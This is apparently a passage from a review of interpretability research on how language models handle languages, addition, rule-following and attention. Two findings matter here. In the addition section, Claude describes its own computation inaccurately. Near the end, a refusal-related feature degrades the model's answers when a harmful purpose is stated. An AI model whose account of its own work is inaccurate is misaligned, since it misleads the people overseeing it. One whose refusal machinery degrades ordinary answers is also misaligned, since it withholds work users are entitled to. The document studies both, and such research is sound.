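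Consistent with this account, the quotation marks in the English prompt promote "large" mainly indirectly, by suppressing features that would otherwise make the English word less likely and its equivalents in other languages more likely. English therefore needs less active selection, which agrees with Harrasse and colleagues' finding that dominant languages have fewer features that are active on most of their tokens.

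Anthropic publicly described the result as a sign of "a kind of universal 'language of thought'", but wrote that Claude uses this shared space only "sometimes". That qualification matters because only 10 of the 27 features appeared in all three graphs.

The default also seems to depend on training. According to *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025), models trained mainly on Japanese, or adapted to it, default to their dominant training language instead of English. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) also disputes the English hypothesis. It found that GPT and Gemini models consistently answered questions better in the original language than in English translation, and takes this as evidence that they process the questions in the original language. But a translation can lose information before the model receives it, so better answers in the original language don't rule out shared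 concepts.

Some of the disagreement comes from the measuring tools. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared three ways of identifying the language of an intermediate state:

- The logit lens converts the state directly into words.
- The tuned lens first applies a correction trained to predict the model's final state.
- A geometric method groups the model's activity by language and checks which group the state most resembles.

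The logit lens gave English much more weight than the other two methods did. For Llama 3.1, it still found a strong English signal in layers where the geometric method already favoured the language of the task. In the most multilingual models, the logit lens and the geometric method both found little English. None of the three methods is neutral. Wendler and colleagues had avoided the tuned lens because training it to predict a non-English answer could remove the English signal they were looking for.

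In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) had Gemma 3 4B translate text and overwrote the residual stream at the last token of the prompt with a state from a prompt that asked for English. At layer 16 of 34, this switched most outputs to English, even when the state came from a different sentence. The sentence's content began to matter one layer later. In a reading test, when the state was replaced with one from a correctly answered version of the same question in another language, the model answered 22% of questions correctly at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. States from other questions left its accuracy near chance.

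Switching to languages other than English mostly worked only from around layers 22 to 24. It hardly worked between closely related languages such as Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish. Qwen 3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B followed the same order, though the steps were less distinct in Llama. These results support a special role for English. But the states that caused the early switch to English came from prompts that asked for English, so the results don't prove that the model prepares an English answer when a prompt asks for another language.

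Qian and Scherrer also tried to reproduce the switch with features from a sparse autoencoder. In pairs where the whole state put 76% to 97% of outputs into English, the features did so for only 0% to 5%, even at four times the strength. Lindsey and colleagues did change the output language with features, but they used a different model (Claude), a different tool and earlier layers. The features may have failed in Gemma because of which ones Qian and Scherrer chose, or because the autoencoder didn't capture a small part of the state. It could also be that some of what determines the output language doesn't divide into sparse features, in which case an attribution graph would have no interpretable node for it.

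## Does the model add numbers by a general method or by many partial rules?

The antonym swaps did not show whether Claude applies a general rule or uses a stored table of opposites. Addition is a better test because the general rule is well known. The school method adds the digits column by column from the right and carries whenever a column reaches ten. It works for numbers of any length, so we can check whether a model follows its steps and whether the model fails on sums that the school method would get right.

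### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" and found paths that run in parallel. One path estimates the sum. Features for the rough size of each number activate a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which activates features for sums near 92. Another path handles only the last digits. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a lookup feature for that pair of endings, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. A third path, of medium precision, helps narrow the estimate. The paths meet in features for sums ending in 95, and the model writes "95".

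This works because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, the final 5 leaves only 95, so the estimate can be off by several units and the answer will still be exact. The model also doesn't need a feature to record the carry from 6 + 9, because the estimate that the whole sum is near 92 makes the tens digit 9 instead of 8. The method can fail when the estimate falls midway between two candidates. An estimate of 90 would fit 85 and 95 equally well, and a wrong choice would be off by ten.

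To test the graph, the researchers suppressed groups of features by setting them to the negative of their normal activity. Suppressing the features for either last digit weakened the whole last-digit path but left the features for sums near 92 mostly intact. Suppressing the features for the numbers' rough sizes did the reverse. The two paths are therefore largely separate in the original model too. Suppressing the features for the final 6 made the model answer "98", as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to itself. But suppressing those for the final 9 gave "91", although 6 + 6 ends in 2. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into these numbers.

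### Operand plots

For two-digit addition, researchers can use operand plots as well as sample texts to label features. An operand plot is a grid of 100 by 100 cells, one for each problem from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99, and the shading of each cell shows how active the feature is at the equals sign. The plot therefore shows all of the 10,000 problems on which the feature is active.

| Kind of feature | Example | Shape on the plot |
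|---|---|---|
| Add | One number ends in 9 | Evenly spaced stripes |
| Lookup, exact | The numbers end in 6 and 9 | A grid of points |
| Lookup, rough | About 36 plus about 60 | A patch |
| Sum, exact | The sum ends in 5 | Evenly spaced diagonal lines |
| Sum, rough | The sum is near 92 | A diagonal band |

An ideal 6-and-9 feature would be active on 200 of the 10,000 problems. An ideal "sum ends in 5" feature would be active on 1,000, because eight other ordered pairs of last digits, such as 7 and 8, also give a 5.

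Why does the model need the lookup features, instead of going straight from the two numbers to their sum? Suppose a feature reads both numbers directly. Its input before the threshold is then one amount that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second. Write f(a, b) for this total minus the threshold, so that the feature is active when f is positive. It follows that

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4).

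A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, which makes the left side positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive, so the feature is also active for a sum of 4 or 6. A feature that is active for only one sum therefore needs an intermediate step that responds to particular pairs, which the lookup features provide. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this constraint comes from the architecture of both the model and the cross-layer transcoder. The model must solve this problem somehow, but the particular set of lookup features could partly reflect the transcoder.

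The same pattern holds for other problems. When the researchers kept only features active on at least ten of the 10,000 problems, most of the fixed connections between them made sense, running from add features to lookup features to sum features. Almost no feature represented the complete answer until the very last layers.

### What the model says it did

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, then asked how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Their graph for the "95" in this conversation contained the same add, lookup and sum features as before.

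The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, which mostly describe the school method, while training produced the addition circuit by a separate process. The model's explanation doesn't match the circuit because it omits the estimate of the sum's size, which interventions show the model uses. The graph also lacks a carry, but that alone would be weak evidence of a mismatch because graphs leave so much out.

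### The same feature in tables and citations

The 6-and-9 lookup feature is also active in many texts that contain no written sum. Lindsey and colleagues describe three:

- In a table of astronomical measurements, the model has to predict the minute at which an observation ends. Earlier observations lasted 38 to 39 minutes and this one began at minute 6, so it should end around minute 45.
- In a table of business costs, one column rises by about $9,000 a month. The last entry was $26,880, and 26 thousand plus about 9 thousand gives the 35 in the next entry, $35,820.
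- In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model has to predict the year. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995.

The researchers' graph for the citation contained five features they recognised from the simple sums, along with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0. Suppressing the lookup feature changed the predicted year, mainly through its effect on the features for the sum. When the researchers replaced it with the lookup feature for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model adds 9 and 9.

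This is the strongest evidence of reuse so far. If the model had simply memorised the article's year, changing the lookup feature would not have changed its answer to 1998. The researchers tested only the citation this way. For the other two texts, we know only that the feature was active and that an addition would explain why. The researchers also could not explain how the model determines, across three such different texts, that it should add and which numbers to add.

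The model can use a sum as an intermediate step in a larger calculation. Given "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", it correctly writes "27". In the graph, the features for 4 + 5 have two opposing effects. They promote the output "9" by default, but together with features for the type of expression, they also activate features that use 9 as an intermediate result. This suggests that one addition mechanism can serve several larger computations, while other features determine how the model uses the sum.

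### Lookups, heuristics and rotations

Most researchers who have studied addition in open models describe it as either an algorithm or a collection of heuristics, according to *Addition in Four Movements* (2025).

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic using many heuristics. They found that about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) in the middle and late layers of Llama 3 8B were enough to preserve most of its arithmetic performance. An automatic procedure matched 91% of these neurons to at least one simple pattern. When the model computes 226 − 68, for example, one neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, while others respond when the first number is even. Each slightly raises the score of the right answer, 158, and together they make it the most likely output. The researchers call this a "bag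 of heuristics", something between memorisation and an algorithm.

To test this, the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that the heuristic should help with, and by less on other problems. When the model got a problem wrong, it had enough relevant neurons, but their combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker than on problems it got right. One weakness, which the researchers acknowledge, is that people chose the categories. A neuron also counted as a match if its pattern overlapped with a category by as little as 60%.

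Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with how models represent numbers. They describe the state for a number a as

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100],

where C is a matrix that places these nine values in the residual stream. The first value grows steadily with the number. Each cosine and sine pair gives the position of a hand on a dial that completes a turn every T numbers.

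To add two numbers, the model would add their turns on each dial. On the period-10 dial, 36 is at 6/10 of a turn and 59 is at 9/10, which add up to one and a half turns, so the hand stops at 5. On the period-100 dial, 36/100 and 59/100 of a turn add up to 95/100, so the hand stops at 95. Neighbouring numbers on the period-100 dial are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error can confuse 95 with 94. That mistake is less likely on the period-10 dial, where neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart.

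In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, attention heads copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token, MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the model's real state for one number with the fitted helix, the score of the right answer rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real state and 6.13 for a standard nine-dimensional summary of it. The helix therefore keeps most of what the model uses to add. However, it did worse than the standard summary on three of five other tasks, including a form of multiplication. The helix of the sum also mattered less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other models.

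They also could not find the step that does the rotating. Combining two angles requires products, as in

cos(a + b) = cos(a)·cos(b) − sin(a)·sin(b),

and a plain sum of separate contributions from a and b can't produce them. This is the same obstacle that the lookup features get around in Claude.

| Description | Size of the sum | Final digit | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup features (Ameisen and colleagues) | Rough lookup and sum features | Lookup features for pairs of last digits | The tool may shape the features |
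| Bag of heuristics (Nikankin and colleagues) | Neurons for ranges of results | Neurons for remainders and digit patterns | People chose the categories |
| Rotation (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | The steady component and the period-100 dial | The dials with periods 2, 5 and 10 | The rotating step is missing |

All three studies describe a model that computes rough and periodic information in parallel and then combines it. The main disagreement is whether this counts as an algorithm. Different models don't explain the disagreement, because the second and third studies both examined GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B. However, some of Claude's features don't fit the rotation account, such as those for results that start with particular digits. Ameisen and colleagues take these as a sign that the helix is only an approximation.

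### Do the accounts fit together?

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) connects the neurons to the dials. It tests Llama 3.1 8B on questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and only later converts 14 into February, even though models represent the months on a circle and it could simply move six steps round it.

The researchers showed this by moving internal states between tasks. A state from "6+8=" made the model answer a question about months with "February". In the other direction, a state from the August question made it complete a written sum with 14, or sometimes 114. When the model named the wrong month, as it could for twenty months after October, this transfer still recovered the correct sum in 63% of cases, so in those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

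Just 28 neurons in one layer perform this addition for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. They form clusters, each of which computes the sum for a dial with a different period, such as 2, 5 or 10. A neuron that looks like an isolated heuristic on an operand plot can therefore be part of an orderly group, so "bag" is a misleading word for this part of the computation, at least in this model. The evidence for the dials is less complete than the evidence for the transfer, because the researchers had to amplify the dials tenfold to steer the answers.

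Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether Llama 3 models reuse the same neurons when a calculation is written as symbols, Python code or a word problem. They found a small set of neurons that mattered in all three formats. When a model failed a problem in one format, they copied in these neurons' activity from a format in which it had succeeded. This corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions, while copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none.

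The 97% result shows that the formats share a way of representing the answer, but it is weaker evidence that they share every step leading to it. The copied activity came from a run that had already computed the right answer, so the neurons may just have delivered that answer to the output. Only 54% of the shared addition neurons fell into exactly the same heuristic categories in all three formats, although the categories overlapped substantially.

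### Where the method breaks down

Longer sums are a better test of whether a model uses a general method. Most models write the leftmost digit of the answer first, but a carry that starts at the far right can change every digit before it. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) propose in *The Lookahead Limitation* that models look only one digit ahead to predict a carry.

Looking one digit ahead is enough to find the first digit of 147 + 293, because the middle digits add up to 13 and carry a 1 whatever the last digits are. In 147 + 255, the middle digits add up to 9, so they carry a 1 only if the last digits do. Since 7 + 5 = 12, they do, and the answer is 402. But a model that looks only one digit ahead can't determine whether the first digit is 3 or 4.

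Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, which write one digit at a time, failed mostly in these cases. They also struggled with sums such as 256 + 142, where the middle digits add up to 9 and there is no carry. We would expect this if they were guessing. While the models wrote the first digit, a simple classifier could identify the last digit of the answer less than 24% of the time.

The paper also calculates that such a model should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to the observed 94.6% to 98.0%. But that calculation treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally common. With random digits, one pair in ten adds to 9, and the prediction drops to 95%. The failures on the selected problems are therefore better evidence than the match in overall accuracy. Adding more numbers makes guessing more common, because larger carries are possible. With four numbers, 9 of the 37 possible column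 totals leave the carry uncertain.

When Qwen3 4B adds three ten-digit numbers, it seems to represent the carry as a continuous quantity (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *The Shape of Addition*). In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the ones column to 11, so the hundreds column receives 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. The correct carry is the whole part, 1. A small error in the model's estimate doesn't change the carry at 1.51, but at 1.98 it can push the carry up to 2 and make the digit wrong by one. The model's errors were concentrated near these whole-number thresholds. Much of this evidence comes from classifiers and maps of the model's activity, not from interventions.

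These failures resemble the weak point in Claude's method. In each case, the model computes individual digits exactly but estimates the carry between them, and the estimate is least reliable near the point where a carry begins. The studies of longer sums tested fairly small models that had to answer without written working, so they don't show how well the best current models add. A model that writes out each column can follow the method taught in school. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) points out that one model may also use both heuristic and exact computation.

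### An abstract concept in a piecemeal procedure

Of the five tests, addition does best on reuse. The model uses the 6-and-9 feature for both bare sums and publication years, and the swap to 1998 shows that the feature has a causal role in computing the years. Feucht and colleagues add good evidence of invariance, since "August" and "8" lead to the same internal sum. Addition also passes the recombination test, because the model combined a substituted last digit with a decade it had worked out separately. The case is weak on extension, because the models fail on longer numbers in ways that the school method would not.

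The same lookup feature can help to add minutes, dollars or years, but it can't help with 7 + 8, which needs a different feature. Memorising pairs doesn't in itself make a procedure less general. Schoolchildren also memorise single-digit sums, but their method is general because it applies one carrying rule to every column. The circuit traced in Claude has no such rule. A model can therefore use abstract concepts, such as "a sum that ends in 5", across many subjects without having an equally abstract procedure for producing them.

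A transformer can learn the missing rule. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small model that developed an explicit representation of the carry when trained only on multiplication with spaces between the digits. The paper suggests that large models lack a systematic representation because their training data never required one.

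## Can the model apply one rule to any items it is given?

Claude's addition circuit needs a separate lookup feature for each pair of digits, but some tasks can't be solved with stored pairs. Suppose a model has to continue "iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ks ixe". The answer is "ks", because the third item in each complete group repeats the first. The items are random word fragments, so nothing the model has memorised about them helps. This is the strictest form of recombination, because the rule has to work with any contents. When researchers replaced Texas with California or "small" with "hot", the new contents were familiar, so the model may have had a stored answer for them.

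Standard attribution graphs are poorly suited to finding such rules because they hold attention fixed, and the rule often lies in which earlier positions the attention heads attend to. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output, which shows that the model copied the name, but not why it copied that word instead of "visiting". The graph for the multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War has the same gap.

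An attention head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position it can attend to. The dot product of the query and each key is an attention score. The head converts these scores into weights that add up to 1, then copies information from each position in proportion to its weight. To explain a rule that works through attention, researchers have to explain why a particular query matches a particular key.

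### Induction heads

The best-understood rule of this kind continues a repeated pattern. If a text contains A followed by B, and A occurs again, an induction head promotes B. Elhage and colleagues described these heads in 2021 in models with two layers and no MLP layers. In an Anthropic research update from July 2025, Olah restates the mechanism in terms of features. Applied to Aunt Sally, it has three steps:

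1. A "previous token" head in an earlier layer copies information from each token to the next one. The position of "Sally" then has a feature for "the previous token was 'Aunt'".
2. At the second "Aunt", the induction head computes a query that matches keys with this feature, so it attends to "Sally".
3. The head converts the "Sally" feature into a "say Sally" feature, which promotes the word as the next token.

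The steps are the same for any pair of words, including invented ones. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues connected induction heads with in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, switching off heads showed that induction heads support this ability in small attention-only models. The heads also appear abruptly during training, at the same time as in-context learning improves sharply.

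This rule is general but literal, because it works only on exact repetitions. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for browsing what a head attends to across many texts, and uses it to find looser versions of it in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One head matches rhymes. At the end of "gleam", it attends to the line break that followed "dream" and promotes another line break. Its query contains a feature for the vowel sound instead of one for a particular word, but the copying step is the same as in a literal induction head. Other heads match words across languages, antonyms, or the first items of two lists.

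### Function vectors

An induction head can't complete "hot: cold, tall: short, small:" by itself, because "large" isn't in the prompt. In 2023, Todd and colleagues found that a small set of attention heads represents the task, such as "give the antonym". To identify these heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, which hides the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The combined output of the most effective heads is called a function vector. Adding it to an unrelated prompt can make the model perform the task.

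*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) cites research showing that function vectors can change a model's behaviour without staying the same across input formats. A model might therefore represent the rule "give the antonym" one way when the prompt is a list of pairs and another way when it is a question.

A related mechanism selects items from a list. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) describes heads in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model whose queries contain a condition, such as "is this fruit?". The keys contain the items' meanings, so the heads attend to the items that satisfy it. The same heads can represent different conditions.

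### From tokens to variables and back

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) present the most detailed evidence that models handle arbitrary items. They tested models on puzzles like the one about "iac" and "ilege". Each puzzle follows one of two rules, ABA or ABB, where A and B can stand for any token. Llama 3.1 70B, their main model, solved 95% of the puzzles after seeing two examples. They propose that it does so in three stages.

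| Layers | Heads | What they do | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Symbol abstraction heads | Turn tokens into variables | "iac ilege iac" becomes A B A |
| Middle | Symbolic induction heads | Predict the next variable from the earlier groups | A B is followed by A |
| Late | Retrieval heads | Turn the variable back into a token | A is "ks" in this group |

A symbol abstraction head is an attention head that turns a token into a variable. At the third item of a group, it attends to the earlier item that matches, which in "iac ilege iac" is the first. It then copies mainly that item's position within the group, and much less about which token it is. The position is enough for the model to treat the token as an A, because it marks the token as the same as the first item.

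To find these heads, the researchers used pairs of prompts that contain the same tokens in different roles:

- ABA: "iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ks ixe"
- ABB: "ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest, ixe ks"

The complete groups end in the same tokens in both prompts, and "ks" is the right answer to both. The researchers copied a head's output at the end of each complete group from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. If that output represents a variable, the model should now apply ABB to "ks ixe" and answer "ixe". This answer is wrong for both original prompts, so the copied activity can't simply have brought the answer with it. They scored each head by

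s = [z\*(ixe) − z\*(ks)] − [z(ixe) − z(ks)],

where z is the model's score for a token before the change and z\* is its score afterwards. If "ixe" starts 3 points behind "ks" and ends 1 point ahead, for example, s is 4.

Copying the activity at the ends of the groups had an effect in early layers; at the last position of the prompt, it had an effect in middle layers. To find the retrieval heads, the researchers kept the rule the same and swapped the two tokens in the incomplete group. Here the effect appeared in late layers. The order of the three effects fits the proposed stages.

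They also switched off the heads of each type, starting with the highest-scoring. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. With random heads, or low-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to switch off almost all of the model's 5,120 heads to get the same result. The model therefore needs these heads to solve the puzzle.

The evidence of invariance is also strong. A classifier trained to read the rule from the heads' outputs was more than 98% accurate on puzzles made from completely different tokens. Bernardi and colleagues recommend this kind of held-out test. However, the heads' outputs contained some information about the particular tokens as well as the variable. The researchers leave open whether the models carry out symbolic operations exactly or only approximate them.

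Symbolic induction heads are largely the same heads as those identified with function vectors. Despite their name, they are mostly not the induction heads that continue repeated text. Across all heads in the model, the symbolic induction score had a correlation of 0.86 with the score used to find function vectors, but only 0.11 with the score for ordinary induction. In these puzzles, a function vector may be a prediction of the next variable.

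Yang and colleagues tested 13 open models from four families, with 124 million to 72 billion parameters. All the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models had the three types of head and solved the puzzles almost perfectly when given ten examples. The GPT-2 models did poorly, and the researchers found no robust evidence of symbol abstraction heads in them.

The researchers found the same three stages in two other tasks, analogies between strings of letters and verbal analogies based on antonyms or synonyms. The model used many of the same heads for the letter strings as for the puzzles. For the verbal analogies, the correlations were lower and sometimes negative. The model seems to use a similar strategy for all three tasks but partly different heads. This is weaker evidence of reuse than the addition feature that also worked in a journal citation.

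### A right answer without the rule

Training on varied examples may produce these mechanisms. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small models from scratch on ABA and ABB puzzles. They calculated the average difference in activity between the two rules at the end of the example, then added it to the model's activity on new prompts. The "flip rate" is the share of these prompts on which the model then gave the other rule's answer.

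In one experiment, researchers gave some tokens a fixed role during training, so that each of these tokens appeared only as A or only as B. When every token had a fixed role, the models still solved new puzzles of the same kind almost perfectly, but the flip rate fell from 98% to nearly zero. The models had learned each token's role instead of the rule. When the researchers reversed the roles, such models failed if their vocabulary was 100 tokens but passed if it was larger. Accuracy on familiar kinds of puzzles therefore can't show whether a model has learned the rule.

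Without fixed roles, the flip rate was 0% with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, 5% with 100 and close to 100% with 500 or more. With 100 tokens, training on ten rules instead of two raised it from 5% to 95%. A network made only of MLP layers also reached 100%, so attention was not necessary. But the transformers reproduced only the first of the three stages found in large models. They applied the rule by rotating the activity at the last position, without symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. The experiments may therefore explain how a model learns to recognise a rule better than they explain how a large model learns to apply it.

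### Which item goes with which

A retrieval head can turn A into "ks" only if the model has linked the two for the length of the prompt. This linking, called binding, is also necessary in ordinary text, where a model has to keep track of who owns what. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", for example, a model should answer "tall". Feng and Steinhardt proposed that models do this with binding IDs. As Li and Webb explain, the model adds one abstract identifier to both "Alice" and "friendly" and another to both "Bob" and "tall". At the second "Bob", it finds Bob's identifier and retrieves the attribute with the same identifier. The identifiers don't depend on the words, so the method should work for any names and attributes.

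Later research suggests that these identifiers often record order of mention. Prakash and colleagues, in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), found that models use ordering IDs to look back and retrieve bound information. According to *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026), Gur-Arieh and colleagues then found that this mechanism becomes noisy in the middle of long lists, where models rely more on two other mechanisms. One finds the answer through the word it is paired with, and the other uses a direct pointer to the answer.

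*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) confirms the weakness in Gemma 2 2B, using lists of sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer". An algorithm that retrieves each item by its position described the model very well at both ends of the list but much less well in the middle. The rule can bind many kinds of items, but not an unlimited number of them. A computer program storing the same list would retrieve the fifth entry as reliably as the first.

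Training can also change the method a model uses to bind items. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) used text prompts with up to eight objects to compare models trained only on text with models also trained on images. The text-only models bound items mainly by position, while the models also trained on images mainly matched the items' content, a method that doesn't depend on where an item appears in the list.

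Bindings sometimes have to change, as when two boxes swap contents. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) describes a circuit that handles this. The study used boxes named by letters, single-token objects and only one swap, which is much simpler than tracking events in a story.

### Tracing attention through pairs of features

In July 2025, Anthropic extended attribution graphs to cover attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the query position and one at the key position:

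score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i · b_j · (u_iᵀ W_QK v_j) + terms for biases and errors.

Here a_i is the activity of feature i at the query position and u_i is its direction. Similarly, b_j and v_j are the activity and direction of feature j at the key position. The matrix W_QK combines the head's query and key weights, so the part in brackets measures how well the two features match in that head. If the features have activities of 2 and 3 and their match is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. A negative match lowers the score.

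The researchers also calculated how much each head contributes to each edge in a graph. This is very hard with transcoders, because the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. They therefore used sparse autoencoders at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. But the steps through MLP layers are then no longer linear, and an edge may hold only for the prompt at hand. The method also explains the score of one position at a time, although a head's attention depends on how all the positions compare. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the space in which queries and keys interact into a few interpretable components.

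For Aunt Sally, the new graph does explain why the model copies the name. The relevant heads attend to names in general, and especially to names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the features for such names at "Sally", only in the attention calculation, and the model then predicted generic aunt names. They had to do this in roughly 3% to 10% of the heads, probably because other heads take over when one stops attending.

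Claude's mechanism is therefore more complicated than the textbook induction head. In a version with "Aunt Mary Sue", a literal match on "Mary" and a looser match on names of aunts and uncles contributed separately. The model can repeat any name, but it uses both a rule that ignores content and its knowledge of names and families.

For the question about the Second World War, the heads' keys contain "correct answer" features, and their queries contain features for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. Suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C shifted the model's answer. This explains how the model selects the option it has marked as correct. How it identifies 1945 as correct is still only partly known, because error nodes hide some of the inputs. In the French antonym prompt, the method also identified the heads that turn smallness into largeness,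 which the original graph had missed.

The clearest sign of a rule that works across subjects came from yes-or-no questions. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, its "concordance heads" attend to "banana" if the stated colour fits, and its "discordance heads" do so if it doesn't. The model doesn't seem to recall the colour first and then compare it with the one in the question. Replacing the "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". This is good evidence of reuse, although for the sums the researchers report only what the heads attended to, not the effect of changing it.

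### One rule or several?

A head that follows a rule on a few prompts may do something else on others. Luger and colleagues checked this for the head that selects multiple-choice answers. None of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It also helped the model classify the sentiment of a text and follow a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, it copied content that the model had marked as relevant. The features that mark this content differ between tasks and point in almost unrelated directions in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them to similar directions. The researchers' best guess is that the head has one general function, but they can't yet describe it precisely enough to test it on every text.

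Another head was less general than it seemed. Claude splits a year such as 1776 into the tokens "1" and "776", and this head attends from the second to the first. When the researchers tried different years in the same prompt, it attended strongly only for years up to 1986, although the feature pairs had suggested that it would do this for every year from 1000 to 1999. The attention patterns had not revealed this limit either. The same head also connects the parts of long words and pairs of line breaks, so even a clear rule may account for only part of what a head does.

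A model can also have a general mechanism that fails because something else interferes with it. In preliminary results Anthropic published in November 2025, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 multiple-choice questions, each with two options. When the researchers added a statement that the user had a harmful purpose, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as random guessing.

The model still seemed to recognise the right answer, since the "correct answer" feature was more active on the right option than on the wrong one in about 93% of cases. But the answer-selection heads no longer reliably attended to that option. A "refuse and redirect" feature in the query, normally active when the model declines a harmful request and offers an alternative, interacted negatively with "harm detection" features in the keys. This lowered the attention scores enough that the wrong option often received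 the higher score.

Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93%. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer attention heads had the same effect, which is strong evidence that the interference works through attention. The evidence for the other half of the explanation is weaker, because suppressing the "harm detection" feature on the correct option did not consistently help, although strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. The researchers suggest that harm detection may be spread across several features.

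The base model, before its training as an assistant, answered all 129 questions correctly even when the user stated a harmful purpose. The researchers don't know whether assistant training created the "refuse and redirect" mechanism or extended one the base model already had.

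## Does the model keep a shared set of concepts for reasoning?

Attribution graphs cover one prompt at a time, so the Dallas experiment did not show whether a question about the governor of Texas would use the same representation of the state. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) looks for representations of words that a model is disposed to output, immediately or later, and tests whether the model also uses them to reason. Anthropic published the study on 6 July 2026, and most of its experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5.

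### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens works poorly in earlier layers, because models represent the same concept differently at different depths. The Jacobian lens (J-lens) corrects for the difference by measuring how a small change at one layer affects what the model says at the current position and all later ones. For each layer ℓ, the researchers compute

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ].

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the residual stream at the end of the model, at the same position or a later one. The derivative is a matrix of how much each number in the final state changes when each number in the earlier state changes slightly. E is the average over all such pairs of positions in a thousand texts of 128 tokens each.

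To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then convert the result into words as the model normally does:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ)).

The function norm rescales the vector, W_U turns it into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words.

The averaging separates what a representation means from how the model uses it in one prompt. In "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a representation of a spider should make "8" more likely. Across a thousand unrelated texts, its most consistent effect should be to make "spider" more likely, and the average keeps that effect. Even a lens built from only ten texts found hidden concepts better than the logit lens or the tuned lens.

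The tuned lens does worse because it is trained to predict the final output. On a question with the hidden step "Mars" and the answer "red", it gave "red" from 38% of the way through the model. The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red".

### The J-space

The lens assigns every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer, called a J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream, so almost any activation can be written as a mixture of these vectors. A mixture is informative only if it uses few of them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of positively weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. For a real activation, they find the nearest point in this set and treat the rest of the activation as outside the J-space.

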